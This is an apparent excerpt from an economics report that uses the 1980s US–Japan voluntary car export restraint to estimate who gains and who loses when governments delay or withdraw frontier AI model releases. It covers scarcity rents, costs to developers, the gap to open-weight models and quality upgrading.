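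We can't tell from these warnings how likely Anthropic thinks another order is. Companies routinely tell investors that policy changes could hurt them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out, and they have good reason to list many risks in a prospectus. But most such warnings concern rules for a whole industry, while Anthropic's concerns a threat to a single firm, which leaves no room for free-riding. The prospectus also indicates that S should include reputational damage as well as lost sales. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes its warning that "significant reputational harm" among customers, employees and investors could follow even if the government later lifts its restrictions.

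## Who gains from the scarcity

Under a voluntary export restraint, much of the scarcity rent goes to the restrained sellers. Rivals outside the restraint can also gain by raising prices or by selling to customers who can't get the scarce product. Economists have estimated these gains for the Japanese car restraint, and their methods show what someone would have to measure after an AI release delay.

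### Calculating the rent

Suppose again that Americans would buy 2 million foreign cars a year at $6,000 each, and that a restraint allows in only 1.68 million, Japan's limit in 1981. Sales fall by 16%. The price rise depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price goes up by 1%. If the elasticity is 2, a price rise of 8% reduces demand by 16%, so each car costs $480 more.

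The people who buy the 1.68 million cars pay about $806 million extra in total, which is the scarcity rent. Another 320,000 cars go unsold. The people who would have bought them valued a car at anywhere from $6,000 to $6,480, so they lose about $240 each on average, or $77 million together. Nobody receives this $77 million, which economists call the deadweight loss, or the lost-trade triangle after its shape on a supply-and-demand diagram.

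The importing country loses $883 million under a voluntary export restraint. Under a tariff with the same effect on the price, it would keep $806 million of that and lose only $77 million.

The sellers also lose their profit on the 320,000 cars they no longer sell, but they gain overall unless that profit was more than $2,520 a car. Actual margins were much smaller. Krishna, Hogan and Swagel (1994), in *The Nonoptimality of Optimal Trade Policies*, put the average list price of a Japanese car in 1980 at $4,130 and its labour and materials cost at $3,800.

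The rent in the example is about ten times the deadweight loss. Atsumi cites a mid-1980s estimate with a similar pattern, in which $2.2 billion to $7.9 billion in rents went abroad and the American deadweight loss was $0.2 billion to $1.2 billion. Most of what buyers lose under a VER is therefore a transfer to sellers, which a study that counted only lost sales would miss.

Feenstra warns in *Estimating the Effects of Trade Policy* (1995) that the result of this kind of calculation is very sensitive to the elasticity and to what sales would have been without the limit, both of which analysts often assume. With an elasticity of 1, the rent in the example doubles to $1.6 billion. If a recession cuts demand at $6,000 to 1.75 million cars, the price rises by only $120 and the rent falls to about $200 million. If demand falls to 1.6 million, the limit has no effect on the price and there is no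 rent.

### When exporters profit from a limit

Japanese carmakers could earn more by selling fewer cars because MITI limited all their exports at once. A single carmaker that cut its exports to raise prices would mostly have lost customers to the others.

Godek (1991), in *Foreign Profits and the Political Economy of Quotas*, calculated how import quotas affect foreign sellers' profits in a hypothetical market. Under free trade, the price is 10 and foreign sellers supply 8 of the 20 units sold. If a government cuts imports by 31% and lets the foreign sellers keep the rent, the price rises to about 11 and their profits rise by about a quarter. Their profits fall below the free-trade level only if imports fall by more than 61.5%.

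The break-even point depends on how buyers and sellers respond to the price. Let *b* be the number of units by which demand falls when the price goes up by 1, *d* the number of extra units that domestic producers then supply, and *f* the number that foreign producers would supply if nothing held them back. Foreign sellers do at least as well as under free trade as long as imports stay above this share of their free-trade level:

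(d + b) / (2f + d + b)

In Godek's example, *b* is 1, *d* is 1.5 and *f* is 2, so the break-even point is 2.5/6.5, or 38.5%. If all three responses are equal, it is 50%. The break-even point is lower when foreign producers can expand more easily, because free competition leaves them with little profit to lose.

The formula assumes straight-line supply and demand, and many sellers who each take the price as given. Feenstra notes that a foreign monopolist can only lose from a quota, because it was already charging its most profitable price. Japanese carmakers were somewhere between these extremes, but their first-year limit was only about 8% below their 1980 exports, so they could have profited even with considerable market power.

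The cost of complying in the acceptance condition can therefore be negative, which may help explain why Japan kept the restraint after the United States stopped asking for it.

### The Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes model

Real car buyers choose among more than a hundred models, and a limit on Hondas does more for the maker of a small Ford than for the maker of a Cadillac. *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 1995), which appeared in its final form in 1999, takes account of this. It remains the best-known estimate of who gained and lost. Levinsohn (1997), in *Carwars*, explains the method in plain language, and Rysman (2009), in *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization*, sets out the version for the VER. It has six steps:

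1. Describe every car model by its price, size, power for its weight, fuel economy and whether air conditioning is standard. The data cover 1971 to 1990 and contain 2,217 observations, each a model in a particular year.
2. Simulate households with different incomes and tastes. Each household buys the car it likes best or no new car at all, and richer households care less about price.
3. Adjust the tastes until the simulated households buy each model in about the same proportions as real households did. The result shows how many buyers a carmaker would lose by raising a price, and which cars they would choose instead.
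4. Assume that each carmaker sets the prices that maximise its own profit, given its rivals' prices. The demand estimates then imply a mark-up for every model, and the price minus the mark-up is the cost of making one more car. Economists estimate this cost because they don't trust company accounts to show it.
5. Find the tax per Japanese car that would best explain why Japanese prices were higher than costs and demand alone would make them. This implicit tax measures how tight the restraint was in each year.
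6. Remove the tax, work out all the prices and sales again, and compare profits and consumers' losses with and without the restraint.

The hardest part is separating the effect of price from the effect of quality that the data don't record. A car with a good reputation can be both expensive and popular, which makes its buyers look indifferent to price. Economists try to correct for this by using the features of competing cars, which affect what a carmaker can charge but are assumed to be unrelated to the unrecorded quality of its own car. Rysman calls this assumption controversial, since carmakers choose features with their markets in mind.

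### Estimated gains and losses

The table compares the published estimates, as Atsumi and Rysman report them, with those in an early draft that Feenstra summarises. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Early draft | Published in 1999 | Standard error of the published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US carmakers' profits | +16 | +10 | 7 |
| US consumers | −18 | −13 | – |
| Net effect on the United States | −2 | −3 | 7.5 |
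| Net effect if the US had used a tariff instead | +12.5 | +8.3 | 8.3 |

The best estimates are that American carmakers gained and American consumers lost somewhat more. The carmakers' estimated gain of $10 billion has a standard error of $7 billion, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between a loss of $4 billion and a gain of $24 billion. The net effect on the country could have been anywhere from a loss of $18 billion to a gain of $12 billion. None of the three published figures with a standard error differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. The estimate of the carmakers' gain also fell by more than a third between the draft and publication, although the policy under study was the same.

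Accounts differ on whether the restraint reduced Japanese firms' profits. Feenstra, citing the draft, reports that profits fell only slightly, because higher prices nearly made up for lost sales. Rysman, summarising the published article, writes that profits rose and that the restraint gave Japanese firms the outcome they could have reached by colluding. On either account the restraint cost them little or nothing, as we would expect from Godek's calculation.

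The tariff figures depend mostly on who receives the rent. In the draft, a tariff that cut Japanese sales by as much as the restraint did would have raised $14.5 billion, turning a net loss of $2 billion into a net gain of $12.5 billion. The United States gave up that revenue by asking Japan to run the restraint.

Tariffs are much worse for foreign producers than a VER is. Resources for the Future's *Import Tariffs and the Market for Vehicles* estimates that tariffs on imported vehicles would raise US-based producers' yearly profits by about $8.5 billion, cut foreign producers' by about $26 billion and cost consumers about $59 billion. Those figures cover imports from every country in a much larger market, so only the direction of the effects can be compared with the VER's.

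The benefit of a tariff to the United States is less certain than the table suggests. In an influential model, the best policy was a tax on Japanese cars. Krishna and colleagues changed one assumption, allowing cars from the same country to differ from each other, and the best policy became a subsidy for imports. Their model is weaker evidence about cars than Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes's, because it fits a few yearly averages rather than thousands of observations, but it shows how much a modelling choice can change the answer.

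### The dispute over the binding years

A limit is binding if sellers would have sold more without it. In years when the car limit was not binding, it created no rent, and any rise in American profits must have had other causes.

*Product Differentiation and Oligopoly in International Markets* (Goldberg, 1995) also models both buyers' choices and competition among carmakers, but it uses a government survey of individual households' spending. According to Feenstra, Goldberg found that the limit was binding in 1983 and 1984, when it raised prices by about $1,000, that it stopped binding when Japan increased it in 1985, and that it was binding again in 1987. Berry and colleagues found almost no effect until 1984 and the largest effects after 1986.

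| Year (April to March for imports) | Imports above or below the limit (cars) | Implicit tax per car in Berry and colleagues' model (standard error) | Binding according to Goldberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | +813 | −$85 ($187) | – |
| 1982 | −1,302 | −$22 ($228) | – |
| 1983 | +19,194 | $1 ($248) | Yes |
| 1984 | +15,250 | $403 ($245) | Yes |
| 1985 | +99,407 | $361 ($303) | No |
| 1986 | +12,707 | $675 ($307) | No |
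| 1987 | −128,617 | $1,558 ($353) | Yes |
| 1988 | −390,696 | $1,490 ($379) | – |
| 1989 | −490,080 | $1,277 ($458) | – |
| 1990 | −594,172 | $1,063 ($469) | – |

The import figures are American counts and differ slightly from Japan's export counts. The limits here also include utility vehicles and cars for Puerto Rico. A dash means Feenstra reports no finding for that year.

Chance could explain the disagreement for 1985, because an implicit tax of $361 with a standard error of $303 could easily be zero. But the estimates for 1983 are incompatible, because two standard errors above Berry and colleagues' figure is about $500, only half of Goldberg's estimate.

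Imports reached the limit in 1983, which seems to support Goldberg. But Japanese firms had reasons to fill their quotas even when demand was weak. MITI based each firm's share loosely on its existing sales, so a firm that shipped too few cars risked a smaller share later. Firms could also store unsold cars in the United States until demand recovered. In 1981 the prime interest rate was almost 19%, which made car loans very expensive, and the chairman of General Motors claimed that Japanese firms had 500,000 unsold cars in stock. However, there were many reports that buyers had trouble finding basic versions of Japanese cars.

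Feenstra's own estimates are closer to Goldberg's. He used small Japanese trucks, which the restraint did not cover, to judge how much car prices would have risen anyway. After allowing for improvements in the cars, he estimated that the restraint added $434 to the price in 1981 and $1,096 in 1984, with standard errors of $250 and $267.

The puzzle is reversed in the late 1980s, when Japan shipped hundreds of thousands fewer cars than the limit allowed, yet Berry and colleagues estimated an implicit tax above $1,000 a car. The limit may still have constrained some carmakers, because MITI divided it among them. The exchange rate may also explain the estimate. The yen rose from about 236 to the dollar in 1985 to about 100 in 1994, which made Japanese production much more expensive in dollars, but Berry and colleagues found that exchange rates had almost no effect on costs. If a stronger yen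 did raise prices, their method may have attributed part of the increase to the restraint. Kim (1996), in *U.S. Strategic Trade Policy and Japanese Automobiles*, found that the exchange rate was crucial to Japanese car prices.

Kim disagrees with the other studies about who collected the extra profit from the restraint. Kim's dissertation finds that quality-adjusted prices of Japanese cars fell steadily from 1981 to 1994, while American carmakers raised their mark-ups substantially in the early 1980s. Kim concludes that Japanese cars did not cause consumers' early losses. The higher American mark-ups fit the view that American carmakers were major winners. The fall in Japanese prices is weaker evidence, because they might have fallen faster without the restraint.

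The choice of years matters most for the American carmakers, which went from heavy losses in 1980 to large profits in 1983. If Goldberg is right, the restraint contributed to that recovery, but if Berry and colleagues are right, it contributed almost nothing, and the end of the recession and the carmakers' own changes explain the recovery. Even by Goldberg's estimates, the restraint had only a modest effect on American production and jobs. Atsumi reports that American carmakers' sales rose by less than Japanese sales fell, since some buyers chose German cars and some poorer households gave up on buying a new car.

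### European carmakers and Japanese suppliers

European carmakers had not agreed to limit their exports, and they seem to have gained a great deal from Japan's restraint. Dinopoulos and Kreinin (1988), in *Effects on the U.S.-Japan Auto VER on European Prices*, found that European firms raised their American prices by nearly a third. In 1984 these increases cost the United States $3.4 billion, more than the $2.4 billion it lost to Japan. Once Japanese sales were fixed, European firms had less reason to fear that raising prices would lose them customers to Toyota or Nissan.

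The transfer to Europe had grown quickly. According to Atsumi, the same study estimated that $1.5 billion was lost to Europe in 1982, $2.3 billion to Japan and $208 million within the United States. The total for the year, about $4 billion, comes to roughly $180,000 for each of the estimated 22,358 jobs the restraint saved.

These European figures may be too high. Dinopoulos and Kreinin got similar results from three separate methods, but they called one of the methods casual evidence. In the early draft of their study, Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes estimated that European firms' profits rose by only about $1 billion a year in 1987–89, while American firms gained $3 billion to $5 billion a year. The two studies' estimates cover different years, and higher prices don't all turn into profit if costs also rise. Still, both studies found that firms outside the agreement gained.

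*Windfall Profits and Vertical Relationships* (Ries, 1993) is an event study of seven Japanese carmakers and 69 of their suppliers. Like Stango's study of credit card issuers, it compares share prices with movements in the wider market. The results indicate that the restraint raised the profits of the firms that made passenger cars. Among suppliers, only large ones and those that made specialised parts or services seem to have shared the benefit. A supplier of ordinary parts was easy to replace, so it had no leverage to ask for more when its customer's profits rose.

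However, share prices move when investors' expectations change. If investors had feared a strict quota or a high tariff, Japanese shares would have risen on news of a mild restraint even if it brought the firms no rent. Ries's result is therefore good evidence that the carmakers preferred the VER to what investors had expected, but weaker evidence that they preferred it to free trade.

### Possible gainers from an AI release delay

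A developer that holds back a model is in a much worse position than Toyota was. Japanese carmakers could make up for lost sales with a modest price rise. But so few organisations had access to GPT-5.6 during its limited preview that, even if they used it heavily, sales of the model were probably far below any break-even point like Godek's. Most of any gain would therefore have gone to someone else or to OpenAI's other products.

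For any seller that might have benefited, the gain has two parts:

gain = (price rise × units it would have sold anyway) + (profit on each extra unit × extra units)

A rival can gain from a delay in two ways: it can earn a scarcity rent by charging more, and it can profit from customers who switch to it. Suppose a rival would take in $200 million from its models over two weeks without a delay, and spend $80 million running them. If a two-week delay lets it charge 2% more without losing customers, it gains $4 million in scarcity rent. If its prices stay the same but new customers raise its sales by 5%, it takes in another $10 million, spends another $4 million on computing, and gains $6 million.

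The most likely gainers are **rivals that already sell a comparable model**, which are in the position of the European carmakers. In 2026, the companies in this position changed within weeks. From the evening of 12 June, when Fable 5 went offline, OpenAI could sell its existing models without competition from it. From 26 to 30 June, Fable 5 was unavailable and GPT-5.6 was in limited preview, so developers such as Google had the best opportunity. From 1 July until OpenAI's general release on 9 July, Anthropic could sell Fable 5 while most customers were still waiting for GPT-5.6. Daily records of usage, new contracts and cancellations at each company would show whether customers switched on these dates.

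Effects on prices are harder to detect. A rival is unlikely to raise its published prices for two weeks, but it might offer smaller discounts or postpone a planned price cut. When prices in an industry are falling, a company can earn a rent by keeping its price the same. Smaller discounts and postponed cuts would show up in invoices and internal pricing plans, but not in public price lists.

**Approved preview customers** resemble the holders of import licences under a quota. If they pay the ordinary price for a model that their competitors can't buy, they receive the benefit of its scarcity, or rent. A software company with early access might finish a product sooner or win a contract. One could measure this gain by comparing the approved firms' sales and contracts with those of similar firms that asked for access and didn't get it. If the developer charged a premium for the preview, it would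 collect the rent itself. A customer that used the model only to repair its own security flaws would benefit from the preview, but that benefit wouldn't be a rent.

**Cloud resellers**, which sell access to other companies' models through their own data centres, could gain by marking up a scarce model or by selling more of its substitutes. Ries's result for suppliers suggests that only a reseller with something hard to replace, such as exclusive access, would keep much of the gain. The evidence would be the difference between what a reseller pays the developer and what it charges customers, before and during the delay. The car studies by Levinsohn and by Krishna, Hogan and Swagel use list prices, so they would miss any rent dealers took by charging more than that.

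Finally, **the delayed firm's older models** may keep customers who would have moved to the new one. During the preview, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-5.5. That revenue reduces the cost of the delay, but it is a gain from scarcity only if OpenAI sold more GPT-5.5 than it would have after an open launch, or avoided cutting its price. Comparing GPT-5.5's usage and prices in the weeks before and after the new model's general release would give a rough indication.

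If customers waited out the 13 days and bought the same models, in the same amounts and at the same prices, as they would have after an open launch of GPT-5.6, nobody collected a rent. Customers would still have lost 13 days' use of a better model, and like the triangle in the car example, this loss would have no matching gain for anyone else. A rival's strong July sales would not show that it had profited from the delay, just as Detroit's 1983 profits don't show what it gained from the VER.

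An event study would not help much with a delay this short. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares in June, and a two-week delay to one competing model would barely move the share price of a company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent. A model like Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes's could work if researchers had daily usage and actual prices for all the main AI models. Even with twenty years of car data, that method produced a standard error of $7 billion on an estimated gain of $10 billion, so over 13 days it would probably detect only a large movement of customers or prices.

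## What a delay costs the developer

Rivals and approved customers may gain part of what a delayed developer loses, but the size of the loss has to be calculated separately. This loss is C in the acceptance condition, so it also determines how strong a threat the developer must see before it agrees to wait. The car studies don't supply a formula for it because they measure the effects of a limit on units sold, whereas a release delay reduces the number of days the developer can sell its model.

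Even a delay of a few days matters because rivals keep working. A developer that starts selling a model two weeks late usually has two fewer weeks to sell it before a rival releases an equally good one, since the delay doesn't change the rival's release date.

### Net delay

The net delay is the number of days between when the developer would have released the model without a request and when it did. Only those days count toward what the request costs the developer.

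The limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, which is the simplest estimate of the delay. OpenAI used the preview for further testing, and if it would have spent five of those days testing anyway, the net delay was eight days. But if talks with officials had already pushed the preview back by a week, adding that week to the full 13 days gives a net delay of 20 days.

OpenAI itself may also have caused the last day or so of the delay. Stan's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026) reported the government's sign-off on 8 July, a day before the release. The company then expected the worldwide rollout to take another 24 hours, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 AI model family* (2026).

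The correction can be large. If officials had asked Anthropic for a 30-day delay on the day in November when it chose to wait six weeks, the net delay would have been zero, because Anthropic was already going to wait longer than 30 days.

The best evidence of when a developer originally planned to release a model is a record made before the government's request, such as a launch schedule or a booking of computing capacity. After the request, a developer that wants to show how much the delay hurt it has a reason to claim an earlier date than the one it had planned.

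### A 90-day lead worth $10 million a day

A frontier lead is the time between one developer's release of a capability and a rival's release of an equal one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer could release a model 90 days before any rival matches it, and would earn an extra $10 million in profit for each day it is ahead. The whole lead would be worth $900 million.

If only this developer has to wait, its rivals' dates stay the same and each day of net delay removes one day of the lead:

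| Net delay | Where the length comes from | Loss | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | GPT-5.6's limited preview | $130 million | 14% |
| 19 days | Fable 5's absence, 12 June to 1 July | $190 million | 21% |
| 30 days | The longest period of early government access in the June order | $300 million | 33% |

The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, but customers got the model back a day later.

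The table treats every day of the lead as equally valuable, but customers take time to adopt a new model. If the profit from being ahead rises steadily from nothing to $20 million a day over the 90 days, the lead is still worth $900 million, but a 30-day delay costs $500 million because the developer loses the last 30 days, when it would have had the most customers. The loss is smaller if customers prepare during the delay and all start using the model on the day it comes out.

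### Who else has to wait

The loss depends heavily on whether the government asks other developers to wait too. The next table assumes that the government asks for a 30-day delay. It also assumes that American rivals and an unrestrained supplier (a seller the request does not cover, such as a Chinese developer) would all match the leader's model on day 90.

| Who waits 30 days | Leader's lead over American rivals | Leader's lead over the unrestrained supplier |
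|---|---|---|
| Only the leader | 60 days | 60 days |
| The leader and all its American rivals | 90 days | 60 days |
| Only the American rivals | 120 days | 90 days |

When all the American developers wait, the leader keeps its full lead over them and earns the same $900 million a month later. At an interest rate of 10% a year, waiting a month for that money costs about $7 million. The developers also earn money from their older models for longer, because none of them has released a replacement. The leader might therefore lose almost nothing, just as the Japanese carmakers lost almost nothing when MITI restrained them all together.

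That result holds only if customers don't see the unrestrained supplier's model as an equal substitute. If they do, the leader's advantage ends on day 90 whatever its American rivals do, and the leader loses $300 million, as if it had waited alone. If a third of the $10 million a day comes from customers who would switch to the unrestrained supplier, the loss is about $100 million.

The leader can gain up to $300 million if only its rivals wait. Who else receives a request may therefore affect a developer more than whether its own delay lasts 13 days or 30.

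GPT-5.6's preview lasted 13 days. Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline for the first five, so OpenAI was at a disadvantage to Anthropic for only the last eight, which would have cost it $80 million at the invented rate of $10 million a day. OpenAI was at a disadvantage to Google, which had no publicly known restriction, for all 13 days.

OpenAI also had less to lose from a delay than a company whose older model trailed its competitors. The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark* points out that GPT-5.5 became the strongest model on general sale once Fable 5 was unavailable. Many of the customers GPT-5.6 would have attracted during the delay were probably already using OpenAI.

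### The gap to open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag offers a check on the invented 90-day lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index that puts several years of releases on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, matched a score that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

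The frontier lead was 64 days, measured on the day Kimi's weights became public. The 93-day figure, which seems to confirm the assumption, also includes the 29 days that had passed since then, and it would keep growing daily until the next strong open-weight release. For earlier releases, Raschka gives 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. If only the leader waits, a 30-day delay removes 47% of a 64-day lead but 23% of a 130-day one.

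Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, and calculates a gap of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set of benchmarks for all past models, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. A developer estimating its own loss should use the tasks its customers pay for, because the gap on those may be quite different.

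Raschka notes that developers may also have reached these scores earlier with private models. If a rival already has an equal, unreleased model, it can launch it during the delay, and the delayed developer's lead is shorter than it appears from past release dates.

A model's time as its developer's best also ends when the developer releases the next one. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5. Fable 5 was offline for 19 of those days, or 23%.

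### The falling price of a given capability

While a finished model waits, it becomes cheaper for others to match. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The fall over a 30-day delay is

1 − 13^(−30/365) ≈ 0.19, or 19%

If a developer could have charged $50 for a piece of work on launch day, a competitor could offer work of the same standard for about $40.50 a month later. Over 13 days, the price would fall by about 9%.

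Roodman (2026) explains in *The plunging price of thought* that the estimate rests on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Prices fall much faster when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that they fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later, which is a drop of 30% over 30 days at the first rate and 12% at the second. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. A delayed frontier model would lose some of that early premium, so the 19% figure may be too low for it.

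Estimates of how fast prices fall also differ between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold on two sets of maths problems, and an earlier Epoch AI range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold. At these rates, prices would fall by between 9% and 43% over 30 days.

Adding the 19% to the 33% of the lead that a 30-day delay removes would count part of the same loss twice, because both figures reflect competition. A better way to include falling prices is to let the daily value of the lead decline. If that value starts at $13.5 million and falls at the 13-fold rate, it reaches about $7.2 million on day 90, and the lead is still worth $900 million in total. The first 30 days are then worth $365 million, or 41% of the lead.

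Even this may exaggerate the effect on profit. Better chips and software also make the delayed model cheaper to run, so the developer's costs fall along with the price. Roodman and Bye also caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to AI's market price.

### Replacing the invented value with published revenue

Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is about $183 million a day. Cloutier and colleagues gave a similar figure, an annual rate of more than $65 billion in August, or at least $178 million a day.

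Anthropic takes in about $2.4 billion over 13 days, at $183 million a day. A delay of that length would cost it less, because most of the revenue comes from models already on sale and some of it pays for computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Subtracting that from revenue leaves about $74 million a day. The margin on extra sales is probably higher than this implies, because some of the computing goes into research and training and doesn't grow with sales.

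Nobody outside the company knows how much of the $74 million depends on having the newest model ahead of rivals. The table shows the loss for three possible shares, assuming only this developer has to wait.

| Share that depends on the lead | Value per day | 13 days | 19 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.7 million | $48 million | $70 million | $111 million |
| About 14% | $10 million | $130 million | $190 million | $300 million |
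| 50% | $37 million | $481 million | $703 million | $1.1 billion |

The invented $10 million a day is therefore plausible for a company of Anthropic's size, but the real figure could be a third of that or several times as much. The share of the lead that a delay removes doesn't depend on the daily value, so a 13-day delay removes 14% of a 90-day lead in every row.

Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 11% implies a profit of about $1.8 billion for the quarter. A 13-day delay would cost about 7% of that profit in the middle row and 26% in the bottom row.

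These figures also change quickly. Mowshowitz reports that revenue grew by 45% in three months, so it averaged only about $127 million a day in the second quarter. For a delay in June, the dollar amounts in the table should be up to 30% lower. Estimating OpenAI's loss on GPT-5.6 would require the same calculation with OpenAI's own revenue and costs. The preview covered all three GPT-5.6 models, so the daily value should include lost sales of the cheaper models as well as the flagship.

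### Withdrawing a model already in use

A delay before release makes customers wait for a model they have never used. Withdrawing a model after release also disrupts work they have already started. They have to switch to another model, rewrite instructions and repeat their tests, and some may not come back.

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it kept its other models running. Developers who had been testing Fable 5 for their own products went back to Anthropic's older Opus models or to GPT-5.5, according to The Next Web. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of fixing real software problems, Fable 5 had scored 80.3% and GPT-5.5 58.6%. GPT-5.5 was also cheaper, at $30 per million output tokens (fragments of words) against $50 for Fable 5. A customer forced to try GPT-5.5 might have kept it for work that didn't need Fable 5.

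Even a small but lasting loss of customers can cost a developer more than the lost days themselves. If a company takes in $183 million a day and 1% of that revenue moves to rivals for a year, it loses about $670 million in sales, or about $270 million after subtracting computing costs at the third-quarter ratio. In the main example, losing nineteen days of the lead cost $190 million.

The Fable withdrawal may have done limited damage because the model had been on sale for only three days, and few customers could have built much on it. Subscribers were also due to have it at no extra charge until 22 June, so Anthropic lost little direct revenue from them for about ten of the 19 days, though it lost the chance to win them over. Withdrawing a model that customers had relied on for a year would be far more disruptive.

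Some of the harm comes from customers' fear of another order. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst quoted by Roytburg (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, expected the dispute to end quickly and then recur within weeks. He also thought foreign customers might gradually switch to suppliers in their own countries. Even after the model returns, customers who fear another order might sign shorter contracts or pay to keep a second supplier ready.

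Anthropic's third-quarter results don't show how much business it lost because of the June withdrawal. Its growth slowed, but Mowshowitz blames problems with data retention in Fable, unpopular Opus models and strong competition from OpenAI, and mentions claims of a seasonal dip. Business Standard reports that the company also told investors it might lose material revenue because of the February ban on federal use and the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. To isolate the effect of the withdrawal, researchers would need to compare customers who had used Fable 5 with similar customers who hadn't.

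### Common errors

Counting postponed sales as lost is a common error. If a company planned to spend $1 million on GPT-5.6 in late June but spent it in late July, OpenAI lost only a month's interest. It lost nothing at the time from subscribers who kept paying while they waited. If sales fall by $130 million during a 13-day delay and customers make $50 million of those purchases afterwards, the developer's loss is at most $80 million, before subtracting what it would have spent to serve the lost sales. The $10 million a day in the main example includes only profit the developer can't recover later.

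Ignoring revenue from the limited preview overstates the loss. If the organisations with early access to GPT-5.6 brought in 5% of the daily value of the lead, the loss falls from $130 million to about $124 million. If they were very large customers and brought in 20%, it falls to $104 million. Anthropic's case needs a similar adjustment for the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 before Fable 5 returned.

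The most serious error for judging a developer's decision is to treat the length of the delay as if it had been known from the start. OpenAI had no fixed end date when it agreed to the preview. Suppose a developer in that position sees a 50% chance of a 13-day delay, a 30% chance of 30 days and a 20% chance of 90 days. With the invented 90-day lead, the expected cost is

0.5 × $130 million + 0.3 × $300 million + 0.2 × $900 million = $335 million

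More than half of the $335 million expected loss comes from the least likely outcome. If the delay turns out to last 13 days, the developer loses $130 million, but the $335 million it agreed to risk is the better figure for inferring how strong the threat was. If the delay had been guaranteed to end after 13 days, the expected loss would have been $130 million, and a much weaker threat would have been enough to get the developer to agree.

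## Changes in what developers release

A restraint can change the products on sale as well as their prices. While Japan limited the number of cars it shipped to the United States, Japanese cars there became more powerful and better equipped. Economists use the term quality upgrading for this shift towards more expensive or better versions when sellers can ship only a limited number of units. An AI developer that faces a government review for each release might similarly release fewer models with more improvement in each. It might also hold back the abilities that attract a review.

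### Why a limit on units favours better products

Suppose a Japanese carmaker sells a basic car for $5,000 and a better one for $10,000. A restraint then makes cars scarce enough for the maker to charge $1,000 more for each. The last row of the table shows a 20% tariff for comparison.

| | Basic car | Better car | Better car's price relative to the basic car's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | $5,000 | $10,000 | 2.0 |
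| Restraint with a $1,000 premium | $6,000 | $11,000 | 1.83 |
| 20% tariff | $6,000 | $12,000 | 2.0 |

Under the restraint, the better car costs 1.83 times as much as the basic one instead of twice as much, so some buyers who would have chosen the basic car choose the better one. Because the tariff raises both prices by the same percentage, it gives buyers no reason to switch.

The economist Rodney Falvey explained in 1979 why the premium should be the same number of dollars on every car. As Feenstra summarises the argument, each car uses one unit of the quota, whatever its price. If better cars earned a higher premium, the maker would ship more of them, and their price would fall until the premiums were equal. Boorstein and Feenstra (1987) proved in *Quality Upgrading and Its Welfare Cost in U.S. Steel Imports, 1969-74* that such a premium shifts imports towards more expensive versions if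 the versions differ in price and buyers will substitute one for another.

A restraint can also lead makers to add features to each model. Bryan and Humpage (1984), in *Voluntary Export Restraints*, point out that the limit on Japanese cars restricted the amount of transport Japan could sell but not the amount of comfort or style. Without a restraint, a feature that costs $500 adds 10% to the price of a $5,000 basic car, so it is worth adding only if buyers value the car at least 10% more. The $1,000 premium raises the basic price to $6,000, so the same feature adds only 8.3%, and the maker will add it if buyers value the car at least that much more.

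Part of the upgrading is therefore wasteful. *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* (Feenstra, 1993) estimated that the average Japanese car contained $1,608 more quality in 1985 than in 1980. About $501 of that was a loss, partly because buyers valued the extra features at less than their cost.

### Japanese cars and trucks

Feenstra first examined the change from 1980 to 1981 in *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81* (1984). According to Feenstra's later survey, quality rose by 7% on average in the restraint's first year, a third of the average price rise.

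Feenstra's later car studies measure quality with a hedonic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature adds to a product's price. The data cover the base version of every Japanese car sold in the United States from 1979 to 1985. The features are weight, width, height, horsepower, type of transmission, power steering and air conditioning. Standard air conditioning added about 19% to the part of the price not due to the restraint, and power steering added about 8%. A car's quality is the combined value of its features, with each feature's value held constant over the years.

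| Index, 1980 = 100 | Price | Quality | Price after allowing for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 119.8 | 107.4 | 111.5 |
| 1982 | 129.1 | 112.8 | 114.5 |
| 1983 | 131.6 | 117.4 | 112.1 |
| 1984 | 138.8 | 121.3 | 114.4 |
| 1985 | 149.0 | 125.8 | 118.4 |

Prices rose by 49% over the five years, and better features account for about half of that. Buyers also moved towards the better models, so the quality of the average car sold rose by 31%, more than the index in the table shows.

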